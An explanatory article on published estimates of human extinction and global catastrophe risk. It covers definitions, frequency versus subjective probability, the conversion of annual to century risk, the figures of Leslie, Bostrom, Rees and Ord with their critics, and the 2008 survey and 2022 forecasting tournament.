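# Estimates of the chance of human extinction or global catastrophe this century, and how to interpret them

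## Outcomes, time spans and the meaning of the probabilities

Estimates of the chance of human extinction or global catastrophe give the probability that humanity, or its civilisation, will not survive a given future period, most often this century. Philosophers, astronomers, risk analysts and forecasters have published such estimates since the 1990s. Some cover a single danger, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or artificial intelligence, and others cover all dangers together. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) surveyed the literature in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* and found 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard.

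The published figures for the century run from far below one percent to one half. Some of that spread is real disagreement about the dangers, but much of it arises because people are giving probabilities of different events over different periods. Even with better definitions, it would be unclear whether a figure for the century describes a physical hazard at all or is mostly a judgement about how people will collectively behave. An asteroid's orbit doesn't depend on what anyone predicts, but whether a nuclear war happens depends on what people do, and they may act on the prediction.

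### What the estimates are estimates of

Human extinction is the death of every human being, or of so many that the species cannot continue. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across the whole range of environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Forecasters who want a definition that someone could check use a population threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on these questions, which had 169 forecasters, defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, according to the institute and Rose Hadshar's account of the results.

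*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) adds two qualifications that most people who quote a figure leave unstated. The concern is early extinction, since humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does. And the extinction of *Homo sapiens* would not necessarily be terrible if equally intelligent and sentient successors replaced it.

Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides it into extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a form with little or no value. Greaves gives examples in which people survive. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave some survivors living at subsistence level who never regain advanced technology. An oppressive regime might use new technology to take control of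 the whole world for good. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

Such outcomes are hard to forecast and harder to verify because they must be "permanent". Greaves observes that someone living shortly after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not be certain whether it would last. Survivors of a disaster could count how many people were left to learn how close the species had come to extinction, but no observation in the year 2100 could settle whether a dictatorship then forty years old had destroyed humanity's potential. People may also disagree about what that potential is worth and which losses of it count as drastic, so an estimate of existential catastrophe depends partly on ethical judgments.

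Collapse of civilisation has no agreed definition, but it usually means a worldwide breakdown of the states, trade and technology on which large populations depend. A collapse from which people recover is not an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, but Beard and colleagues deliberately take a broader view and count civilisational collapse as existential risk. In a reply to them, summarised in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum argues that any such probability is the probability that an event exceeds a minimum severity, and that studies set this minimum differently. An estimator therefore needs both the chance of a nuclear war, for example, and the chance that its aftermath would end civilisation. If these were 20% and 5%, the chance of collapse by that route would be 1%. Baum found that most of the studies in the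 survey had left out the second probability, and so had not measured the probability of existential catastrophe as the survey defined it.

A global catastrophe is a disaster that does serious harm worldwide, but the thresholds that ÓhÉigeartaigh compares differ widely. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited an early collection of essays on the subject, proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, uses a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1% to 5% of humanity, by the estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. It therefore meets Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold but falls well short of the foundation's.

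Broadly speaking, every premature extinction is an existential catastrophe and every existential catastrophe is a global catastrophe, though many global catastrophes leave civilisation standing. Whether a collapse is existential depends on whether civilisation recovers. An existential catastrophe may not count as a global one, however, if the definition requires a certain number of deaths. A bloodless world dictatorship, for example, could be an existential catastrophe without meeting such a threshold. A long decline in births could end the species without any sudden loss of life, so it would not meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, which required more than 10% of humans to die within five years. The foundation's 2016 report, as quoted by ScienceAlert, also included events of "comparable impact", which could cover such cases.

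When one outcome includes another, the narrower one cannot be more probable. The choice of outcome can change the estimate considerably, as forecasts from the tournament's superforecasters show. These are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within a few years, and their median probability by 2100 was 9.05% for a catastrophe and 1% for extinction. The astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting the century, and Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. These two estimates do not necessarily conflict, because they are for different outcomes.

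### Frequency and subjective probability

A frequency is how often a kind of event has happened over a known number of trials or years. On one long-standing view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls finite frequentism, a probability is a proportion of this kind, such as the number of heads divided by the number of tosses.

Some catastrophes are common enough that past frequency gives a rough estimate of their probability. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, counted four natural pandemics in the past hundred years: the influenza pandemic of 1957–58, the Hong Kong flu, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. That rate, 4% a year, implies a 33.5% chance of at least one more in a decade. The result depends on which events are counted and from when; the 1918 influenza fell just outside the hundred-year window. The group's forecasters did not simply adopt the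 historical rate. Their six estimates ranged from 10% to 30% and combined to 22%.

Human extinction has never happened, and nobody would be left to record it if it did, so there are no cases from which to calculate a frequency. Philosophers call this general difficulty the problem of the single case. If a coin is tossed only once, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, however fair or biased the coin is. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted this implication and held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person. The same argument applies to the probability of human extinction, because there is only one humanity.

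One way to estimate the chance of human extinction is to count similar events, such as the extinctions of other mammals. The estimate depends on the class chosen, because humans belong to many classes and the frequency of extinction differs between them. The class that seems most relevant, species with nuclear weapons and laboratories, has only one known member, humans, so it can't provide a useful frequency.

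The lack of observers after an extinction has also led to a dispute about natural hazards, which do have a long geological record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that observed frequencies understate the danger of events that would have left no observers, because anyone able to read the record must live on a planet where no such event has occurred. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects this claim using a simple model. Before each generation there is a fixed chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and each eruption has a known chance of ending life. An observer many generations later finds a record of some eruptions, none of which ended life. Given that life survived, the true eruption rate is probably higher than the observed frequency, since histories with few eruptions are the most likely to leave survivors. But the long survival is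 also evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true rate.

Thomas's argument seems stronger, at least for the kind of case in the model. This helps with volcanoes and asteroids but does little for engineered pathogens, which have no long record to study.

Estimators therefore fall back on subjective probability, a number expressing how strongly a person believes that something will happen. The classic way to define it is through betting. A person's degree of belief in an event is 10% if, at a price of 10 pence, they would as readily buy as sell a bet that pays one pound if the event occurs. This definition is awkward for the end of the world, because a winner could not collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who made such a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999, with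 a payout of a million pounds. The usual solution is to ask what odds a person considers fair, whether or not they would actually bet.

On the orthodox Bayesian account, such beliefs must follow two rules. They must obey the laws of probability, because someone whose probabilities break those laws will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. They must also change in response to new evidence by a fixed rule called conditioning. The account allows almost any beliefs that meet these requirements. In most sciences this freedom does little harm, because evidence accumulates and brings people with different starting points, or priors, closer to agreement. Beard and colleagues note that evidence about existential risk is sparse, so priors have a disproportionate influence.

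One ordinary test of someone's subjective probabilities is whether the things they call 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time. Nobody can run that test on extinction. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal report of the 2022 tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented events. Other people can still examine the reasoning behind a forecast, and Beard and colleagues hold that anyone who offers a subjective probability has to set out the grounds for it, so that others can challenge or revise it.

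A subjective probability can still rest on strong evidence. Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord uses this to put the chance of one hitting Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. That figure is still a degree of belief, but measurements leave little room for a different estimate. For a war or an engineered pandemic, two careful people can look at the same evidence and give estimates that differ by orders of magnitude.

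### From annual risk to risk over a century

Estimates also differ in their time span. Some run to a fixed date such as 2100, and others cover "the next hundred years", which for a book published in 2020 means until 2120. They are easier to compare when converted to annual risk, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not already happened.

Call the annual risk *h*. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *h*)^*n*. The chance that the event happens at some point in those years is whatever remains:

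1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

An annual extinction risk of 0.1% amounts to a 9.5% risk over a century (1 − 0.999^100). Adding the annual risks would give 10%, which is slightly too high because extinction can happen only once. The error grows over longer periods. Over a thousand years, the risk is 63%, but addition would give 100%.

A short run of survival is only weak evidence that the risk of extinction is low. By the same formula, if the annual risk had been as high as 1% ever since 1945, humanity would still have had about a 45% chance of surviving to the present.

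Analysts also work in the opposite direction, from a total probability to an annual rate. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) does this for each participant's forecast of extinction between 2023 and 2100. Five of the 157 participants answered exactly zero, which is an extreme answer for a Bayesian because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

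These calculations hold only if the annual risk stays constant, which is a reasonable approximation for natural hazards. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on the long survival of the genus *Homo*, that natural causes carry an extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than about 1 in 8,700 over a century. Most authors deny that the risk from human-made dangers is constant. Beard and colleagues expect new technology and better government to reduce it, but add that economic development can raise it by making global systems more fragile. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of extinction were 0.01% by 2030, 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100. Spread evenly within each period, that is roughly 0.001% a year up to 2030 and 0.014% a year after that, a more than tenfold rise.

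If the risk varies from year to year, the total risk is one minus the product of each year's chance of survival: 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ). Very different futures can therefore have the same total risk. A risk of a third of a percent a year for thirty years, followed by complete safety, also comes to 9.5% over the century, but it would call for much more urgent action than the same total spread evenly.

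### Reading a figure

A group's estimate is usually given as a median, which is the middle answer when the answers are ranked by size, or a mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 11.3%, almost all of it from the 50% answer.

Before comparing any figure with another, or acting on it, a reader needs answers to the following:

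- Which outcome does it refer to, and where does the threshold lie?
- By when? A figure for "this century" covered 97 years in 2003 and covers fewer each year.
- What is its source? A number that has passed through several hands may have lost its original outcome or date on the way.
- What evidence lies behind it: a count of past events, a model, or somebody's considered guess?
- What human response does it assume? People might go on reducing the danger about as much as they do now, or they might take fright and do far more.
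- Who gave the answers, what exactly was the question, and how did the organisers combine the replies?

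## Estimates by individual authors, from Leslie and Rees to Ord

Most discussions of the subject draw on estimates by the philosophers John Leslie, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord and the astronomer Martin Rees. All four thought the danger serious, but no two estimated the same outcome over the same period.

### Leslie and Bostrom

Leslie, a Canadian philosopher, wrote in *The End of the World* (1996) that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries was "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent". The quotation comes from Michael Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates.

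Leslie's 30% chance of extinction is the bottom of his range, not his best guess, because he put the chance of survival at "perhaps as high as" 70%. Writers usually miss this and say that he gave a 30% chance of extinction, but Bostrom (2006), in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, reports that Leslie put the risk above 30%. The length of the period matters even more. At a constant rate, a 30% risk over 500 years comes to about 6.9% per century, less than half of the one in six that Ord later gave. Leslie based his estimate on a review of the known dangers and on the doomsday argument, a disputed inference from the number of people born so far.

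Bostrom gave his estimate in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity might perish or permanently lose its potential. He called it his "subjective opinion" that a probability below 25% "would be misguided", and added that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no end date, so readers cannot convert the figure into an annual risk. A 25% risk is about 0.29% a year over one century, but about 0.06% a year over five.

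Bostrom's 25% also includes some futures in which humanity survives indefinitely. He counts "technological arrest", in which humanity never develops advanced technology, as an existential disaster.

Bostrom's main argument is that humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to end it in the next century or two, but it has no similar record with the products of advanced technology. He saw no reason to assume that those products would be safe. This is a good argument for ranking human-made dangers above natural ones, but it doesn't justify 25% or any other number. Bostrom said he had no room to explain in detail how his considerations combined. His conclusion didn't depend on the figure, since he thought a probability of about 1% would still deserve very serious attention.

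Bostrom's 2006 essay is clearer about what such a probability means. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom says there was still an existential risk, because people at the time could not rule it out. On this view, a risk depends partly on what people know, and it can disappear when they learn more. He also says that existential risk rises and falls with human action.

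Bostrom warns that the published estimates, including his own, may be biased upward, because people who have thought about the question are more likely to write books about it if they think the risk is large.

### Rees and the survival of present civilisation

In the best-known sentence of *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave "our present civilisation on earth" at best an even chance of lasting until 2100. Tickell (2003) quotes it in a review of the book, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. The sentence implies a risk of at least 50%, but to present civilisation, which could end while billions of people lived on. The book's subtitle, *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, blurred this difference, and later writers have often mistaken the odds for a forecast of extinction.

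Rees considered both malice and mistakes, and the American edition's subtitle named "terror, error, and environmental disaster". The review sorts the more direct threats into three groups. Governments may use nuclear or biological weapons, or fail to act on global environmental problems. Individuals and small groups may attack vulnerable industrial societies, as the September 11 attackers had done two years earlier. Scientists may cause a disaster by accident, for example through a particle accelerator experiment that could theoretically destroy the world. Rees's central claim was that humanity is in more danger now than at any earlier time. He gave the 50-50 odds as an overall judgement of these dangers, rather than calculating them from a probability for each one.

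Tickell accepted much of this account of the dangers but doubted the odds. He pointed to the many predicted apocalypses that never came, and he had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense", at least once people had recognised the problems. The two men could therefore agree about pathogens and weapons but disagree about the odds, because they expected people to respond differently to the dangers.

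Fifteen years later Rees took up the subject again in Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, an interview about his book *On the Future*. He called it "most unlikely" that the species would be wiped out, but he expected "a bumpy ride through this century". He thought people would be lucky to avoid major setbacks to civilisation, which would spread globally because the world is so closely connected. He worried mainly that a larger and more demanding population might push ecosystems past tipping points, and that a small group or even one person might cause a catastrophe with biological, computer or AI technology, by error or by design. He thought global rules on such technology would be harder to enforce than drug or tax laws.

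Rees gave Undark no new odds. His remarks are compatible with the 2003 sentence, since a civilisation can suffer terrible setbacks, or even end, without the species dying out. But "major setbacks" are milder than the end of present civilisation, so the interview doesn't show whether he still held to 50-50.

His original figure also needs adjusting for the years that have passed. It covered 97 years, which implies an annual risk of about 0.71% if the risk is constant. If that rate still held at the end of 2026, the risk over the remaining 74 years would be about 41%.

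### Ord's one in six

Ord's total, unlike the other three, comes with a separate estimate for each danger. *The Precipice* puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, made up as follows:

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
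| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology or a lasting dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI, meaning AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

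The entries add up to 19%, but adding them overstates the total risk, as it does with annual risks. Multiplying the chances of surviving each danger, as if they were independent, gives a total risk of 17.8%, which is close enough to one in six for figures this rough.

In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity can no longer avoid it, which may come long before anyone dies. His estimate would therefore include warming that passed a point of no return in 2110 and destroyed civilisation two centuries later. The estimate also allows for the efforts he expects people to make against these dangers. If those efforts stayed much as they are now, he would put the risk at about one in three.

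The evidence behind the entries varies widely. Astronomers put the chance of an impact in an average century at about one in 1.5 million for asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs. They think they have found all four such asteroids with orbits near the Earth's, so Ord puts the chance for the coming century at no more than a hundredth of the average. Comets are harder to detect and to deflect. Even for impacts, he told Wiblin and colleagues, nobody knows how likely people would be to survive one, for instance by stockpiling food.

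Humanity's long survival puts a low upper limit on the risk from natural hazards, but no such record constrains Ord's larger estimates. He rates engineered pandemics more than 300 times as dangerous as natural ones, mainly because a weapons programme or a murderous cult might try to kill as many people as possible. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and favours lethality only when it helps them spread. Ord attributes less of the danger to the accidental escape of pathogens that researchers have made more infectious or lethal, because these would still resemble natural strains.

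Ord gets his 10% figure for AI by multiplying two guesses. He gives a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future.

The four largest entries, for AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other human-made dangers, make up about 98% of the sum. They are also based on the least measurement, and by definition nobody can study unforeseen dangers. Ord's estimate of one in six is therefore almost entirely his judgement about technologies that do not yet exist or have not yet matured.

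Ord acknowledged that the table should show only "the right order of magnitude" for each danger, and that any entry could easily be three times too high or too low. Changing only the AI entry by that much would put the total between about 12% and 36%. Dividing every entry by three would lower the total to about 6%, and tripling every entry would raise it to about 47%. A factor of three also seems a narrow margin for a danger without precedent. Ord's 10% could be a hundred times too high, but it can't be more than ten times too low, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

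Four years later, in a talk published as *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord reviewed four of the dangers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios, partly because people had acted to reduce them. Climate scientists had also narrowed the range of likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme outcomes seem less probable. Ord points out that people reduced the danger by cutting emissions, whereas the narrower range showed that it had been lower all along.

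He thought the risk from nuclear war had gone up. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to lapse in February 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace, had withdrawn. He now expected nuclear arsenals to grow, which mattered because his estimate in 2020 was low partly because nobody had shown how a war with existing arsenals could cause extinction.

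For pandemics and AI, he found both good and bad developments. COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions, but scientists had produced several vaccines within a year, although experts had expected this to take at least a couple of years. In AI, the largest technology companies had joined a race that he thought would encourage them to cut corners on safety, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously.

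Ord did not change any of his figures. He explained that they were round numbers, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had moved that far. He therefore kept his estimate for nuclear war at one in 1,000, despite an invasion by a nuclear power and the likely return of an arms race. Estimates this coarse are unlikely to change because of events over a year or two.

### Authors who put the risk much lower

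The philosopher William MacAskill, a close colleague of Ord's, put existential risk in the twenty-first century at about 1%, according to Aird. Around the same time, MacAskill argued that people should be slow to believe they live at the most influential moment in history, because there have been many other centuries and there may be many more. Someone who starts from that position needs stronger evidence than Ord's before accepting a very high risk for this century.

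In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong estimated the chance that each of several dangers would either end all human life or cause civilisation to collapse without recovery within a hundred years. Their estimates agree best with Ord's on asteroids, the danger astronomers have measured most. They gave 0.00013%, which almost matches his figure. For nuclear war they gave 0.005%, a twentieth of his estimate, and for climate change 0.01%, a tenth of his. Their range for AI was 0–10%, with Ord's estimate at the top.

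In his book-length report *Climate change and longtermism*, John Halstead expects less warming than researchers once feared and thinks it very unlikely that climate change will end humanity. He still expects lasting effects. On current policy, he puts the most likely rise in sea level at 75 centimetres this century and 10 metres over the next 10,000 years.

Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of The Precipice*, argues that Ord greatly overstates the two risks that contribute most to his total, unaligned AI and engineered pandemics. People have long predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong, so Fodor wants strong evidence before accepting another such claim. He gives 0.05% for AI, 1/200 of Ord's figure, and 0.0002% for extinction by an engineered pandemic, about 1/17,000 of Ord's. These figures are not fully comparable with Ord's, because Fodor's AI figure covers only one route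 to catastrophe and his pandemic figure leaves out collapse. He asked readers not to take his numbers very seriously and said he gave them mainly to show how much he disagreed with Ord.

David Thorstad is a philosopher who has written a long series of articles on inflated risk estimates. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)*, Thorstad (2023) searches Ord's chapter for an argument that would support each pandemic figure and finds none.

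Thorstad starts with Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 for natural pandemics. Ord's own evidence suggests that people are resilient. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and European civilisation recovered. The fossil record contains only one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. Ord concedes that natural disease is unlikely to cause extinction and that most of the remaining risk comes from permanent collapse. But Thorstad objects that Ord never explains why the chance of such a collapse should be one in 10,000 and not far smaller.

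Thorstad examines each route to an engineered pandemic. Pathogens do escape from laboratories, but the US government's thousand-page study of pathogen research, commissioned in 2014, modelled no accident with more than 80 million deaths and did not mention existential risk. The Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists on biological weapons, yet one expert on the programme judged that they never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord's example of a group that wanted to destroy humanity is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 22 people with nerve agents, but Thorstad denies that the cult had this aim. Even if it had, he adds, Ord would still need to show that advances in biology will supply the means.

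Thorstad had remarked in the article that nobody would expect 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 to produce even one existential catastrophe. One reader replied that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some far deadlier than COVID-19. The same reader noted that one can infer little from the current state of amateur biology about what amateurs could do in 2085. Other readers thought Thorstad had cited too few specialists to support his claim that most experts are deeply sceptical.

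Thorstad's main point, that the published evidence doesn't lead to one in 30, still holds after these replies. Ord had already told Wiblin and colleagues that readers of the book need not feel compelled to accept his numbers. He included them because he thought it almost irresponsible to call a risk "serious" without saying how large he believed it to be. But a lack of support for one in 30 is not evidence for one in 3,000 or one in 3 million, and Thorstad's article doesn't offer an alternative estimate. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had published estimates in 2017. Their annual figure for biological warfare and terrorism, as Aird records it, comes to about 0.02% over a century, less than a hundredth of Ord's figure. Thorstad thinks their estimates also lack credible support.

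### Figures for AI alone

People who work on AI often estimate only the probability of disaster from AI, which they call "p(doom)". By autumn 2026, published figures ranged from almost zero to almost one, partly because people define "doom" differently.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. A year earlier Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". His estimate had no time limit and could include disasters that most people survive. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI institute, gave 50%, but only if someone builds a superintelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 5–50% in the same month, depending on the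 definition, and included any scenario in which people doom themselves with AI as one of the causes.

One person's estimate can vary widely depending on the outcome being estimated. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, gave about a 50% chance that humanity would somehow ruin its future irreversibly within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% for an AI takeover. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has also given two figures, but his differ because he took other people's opinions into account. His own impression was above 50%, and he lowered it to 10–20% after considering their views.

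Some of the disagreement would remain under any definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the chance above 95%. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, puts it below 0.01% and considers it less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. By Ord's figure for asteroids, that comparison implies a chance of less than one in a million.

### The estimates as annual risks

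Converting the estimates to annual risk changes their order. Leslie's total of 30% is higher than Ord's one in six, but his annual rate is well under half of Ord's. Rees's annual rate is about four times Ord's, though it is for an outcome that people could survive and recover from. Hubinger's rate, for extinction by AI alone, is higher than any of these.

The conversion spreads the risk evenly over each period, which is not always what the author believes. Ord, for instance, thought catastrophes from AI or engineered pandemics could hardly happen within a year of his book's publication but might well happen later in the century. The estimates are also not independent. Aird cautions that many of the people in his database had read one another's figures or worked together, as Bostrom and Ord did at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than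 it seems.

| Author and year | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Human extinction | 500 years | 30% or more | About 0.07% or more |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential catastrophe | None given | 25% or more | Cannot be calculated |
| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilisation | 97 years, to 2100 | 50% or more | About 0.71% or more |
| MacAskill, 2019–20 | Existential catastrophe | About 80 years, to 2100 | 1% | About 0.01% |
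| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 6 | About 0.18% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction caused by AI | 10 years | More than 10% | More than 1% |

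## Estimates from surveys and forecasting tournaments

A single author's estimate reflects one person's reading and temperament. Researchers have tried to avoid this by asking a group the same questions, at first in informal surveys, then in a tournament with prizes, and also on public forecasting websites. The results show how much informed people agree, but they depend heavily on who took part, and organisers have mostly had to accept whoever was willing.

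### The 2008 conference survey

In July 2008 the participants in a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire. They gave their best guess at the chance of several kinds of disaster before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median answers:

| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
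|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
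| **Extinction from any cause** | – | – | **19%** |

Molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom. The 19% is equivalent to an annual risk of about 0.23%, slightly more than the 0.18% implied by Ord's one in six, although Ord's estimate also covers outcomes other than extinction.

Participants estimated the total separately, so it can be used to check the rest of the table. If the eight dangers are independent, multiplying the chances of surviving each one gives a total extinction risk of 16.4%, or 15.6% without nuclear wars, which "all wars" already includes. Both figures are about three points below the participants' estimate of 19%. Dangers missing from the list could account for the difference. Sandberg and Bostrom had not meant the list to be complete, and respondents added a totalitarian world government, climate disasters, resource shortages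 and asteroid impacts.

Some of the other figures are harder to reconcile. The median for extinction by nanotech weapons was 5%, but the median for extinction by wars of every kind, which would presumably include most uses of such weapons, was only 4%. For AI, the median was 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction, which seems to imply that any AI disaster on that scale would kill everyone.

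The median answers to separate questions can be inconsistent with each other even when each person's answers are consistent, because the person with the middle answer can change from one question to the next. Suppose three people estimate the chances of two dangers. The first gives 10% and 1%, the second gives 1% and 10%, and the third gives 1% for both, so their totals are about 11%, 11% and 2%. The group's median is then 1% for each danger but about 11% for the total.

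This could explain a total that doesn't match its parts, but not why the median for nanotech weapons was higher than the median for all wars. If everyone had answered both questions and nobody had given the weapons a higher estimate than wars, the median for wars would have been at least as high. So either some respondents gave the weapons a higher estimate, perhaps because they had terrorism in mind, or different people answered the two questions.

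Respondents left some questions blank. Sandberg and Bostrom omitted the blanks, although they acknowledged that some might have meant zero. Omitting blanks that meant zero can raise the median a lot. For example, if five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% and four leave the question blank, the median is 5% if the blanks are omitted and 1% if they are counted as zero.

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They suspected several biases, including unpacking bias, in which people give an event a higher probability once they see a list of the ways it could happen. They also suspected the availability heuristic, in which people judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind. They did not report how many people answered. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe probably also worry about it more than most of their colleagues. The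 19% is therefore evidence of little more than what these respondents thought in the summer of 2008.

### The 2022 tournament

In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the economist Ezra Karger listed what he had found before his own forecasting tournament: Ord's personal table, a conference survey that people had answered very quickly, and scattered reports on single dangers. In 2021 he and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research had identified the superforecasters, applied for a grant to do something more systematic. Their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to reach a consensus by combining the knowledge of domain experts with the skill of superforecasters.

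To find experts, the organisers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, biological risks, nuclear war or climate change, and asked their own contacts to pass on the invitation. About 500 people applied. Analysts then used the applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert. They accepted more specialists in AI than in climate change because more of the questions were about AI. The working paper lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some summaries, including the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, swap the two numbers.

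Karger calls this a convenience sample and doesn't claim that it represents experts in general. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider human extinction one of the world's most important problems. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to take part, and three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they didn't believe the risks were serious. These absences may have made the experts look too calm and the superforecasters too worried. Among the experts, the high share who had been to a meetup may have outweighed this effect.

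The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words. Everyone answered the main questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, as well as a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions.

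The organisers paid prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments the most useful. They also set money aside to reward accuracy on the shorter-run questions in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters can expect to earn the most by stating what they believe.

That doesn't work for a question about 2100, since few people would put in extra effort now for a small payment then. The organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed for such questions in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Participants predict what a group of superforecasters or experts will answer, and earn more the closer they come. Karger and his collaborators had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon resolve. A third of the participants had no incentive, a third earned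 money for accuracy, and a third for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and more accurate than the unpaid group.

The test is encouraging, but superforecasters have a good record on short-run questions, so predicting their answers will usually get someone close to the truth. Nobody knows whether this is also true of extinction. The tournament's organisers mostly reported participants' own beliefs about the long-run questions, given with no payment for accuracy, so the main results don't come from reciprocal scoring.

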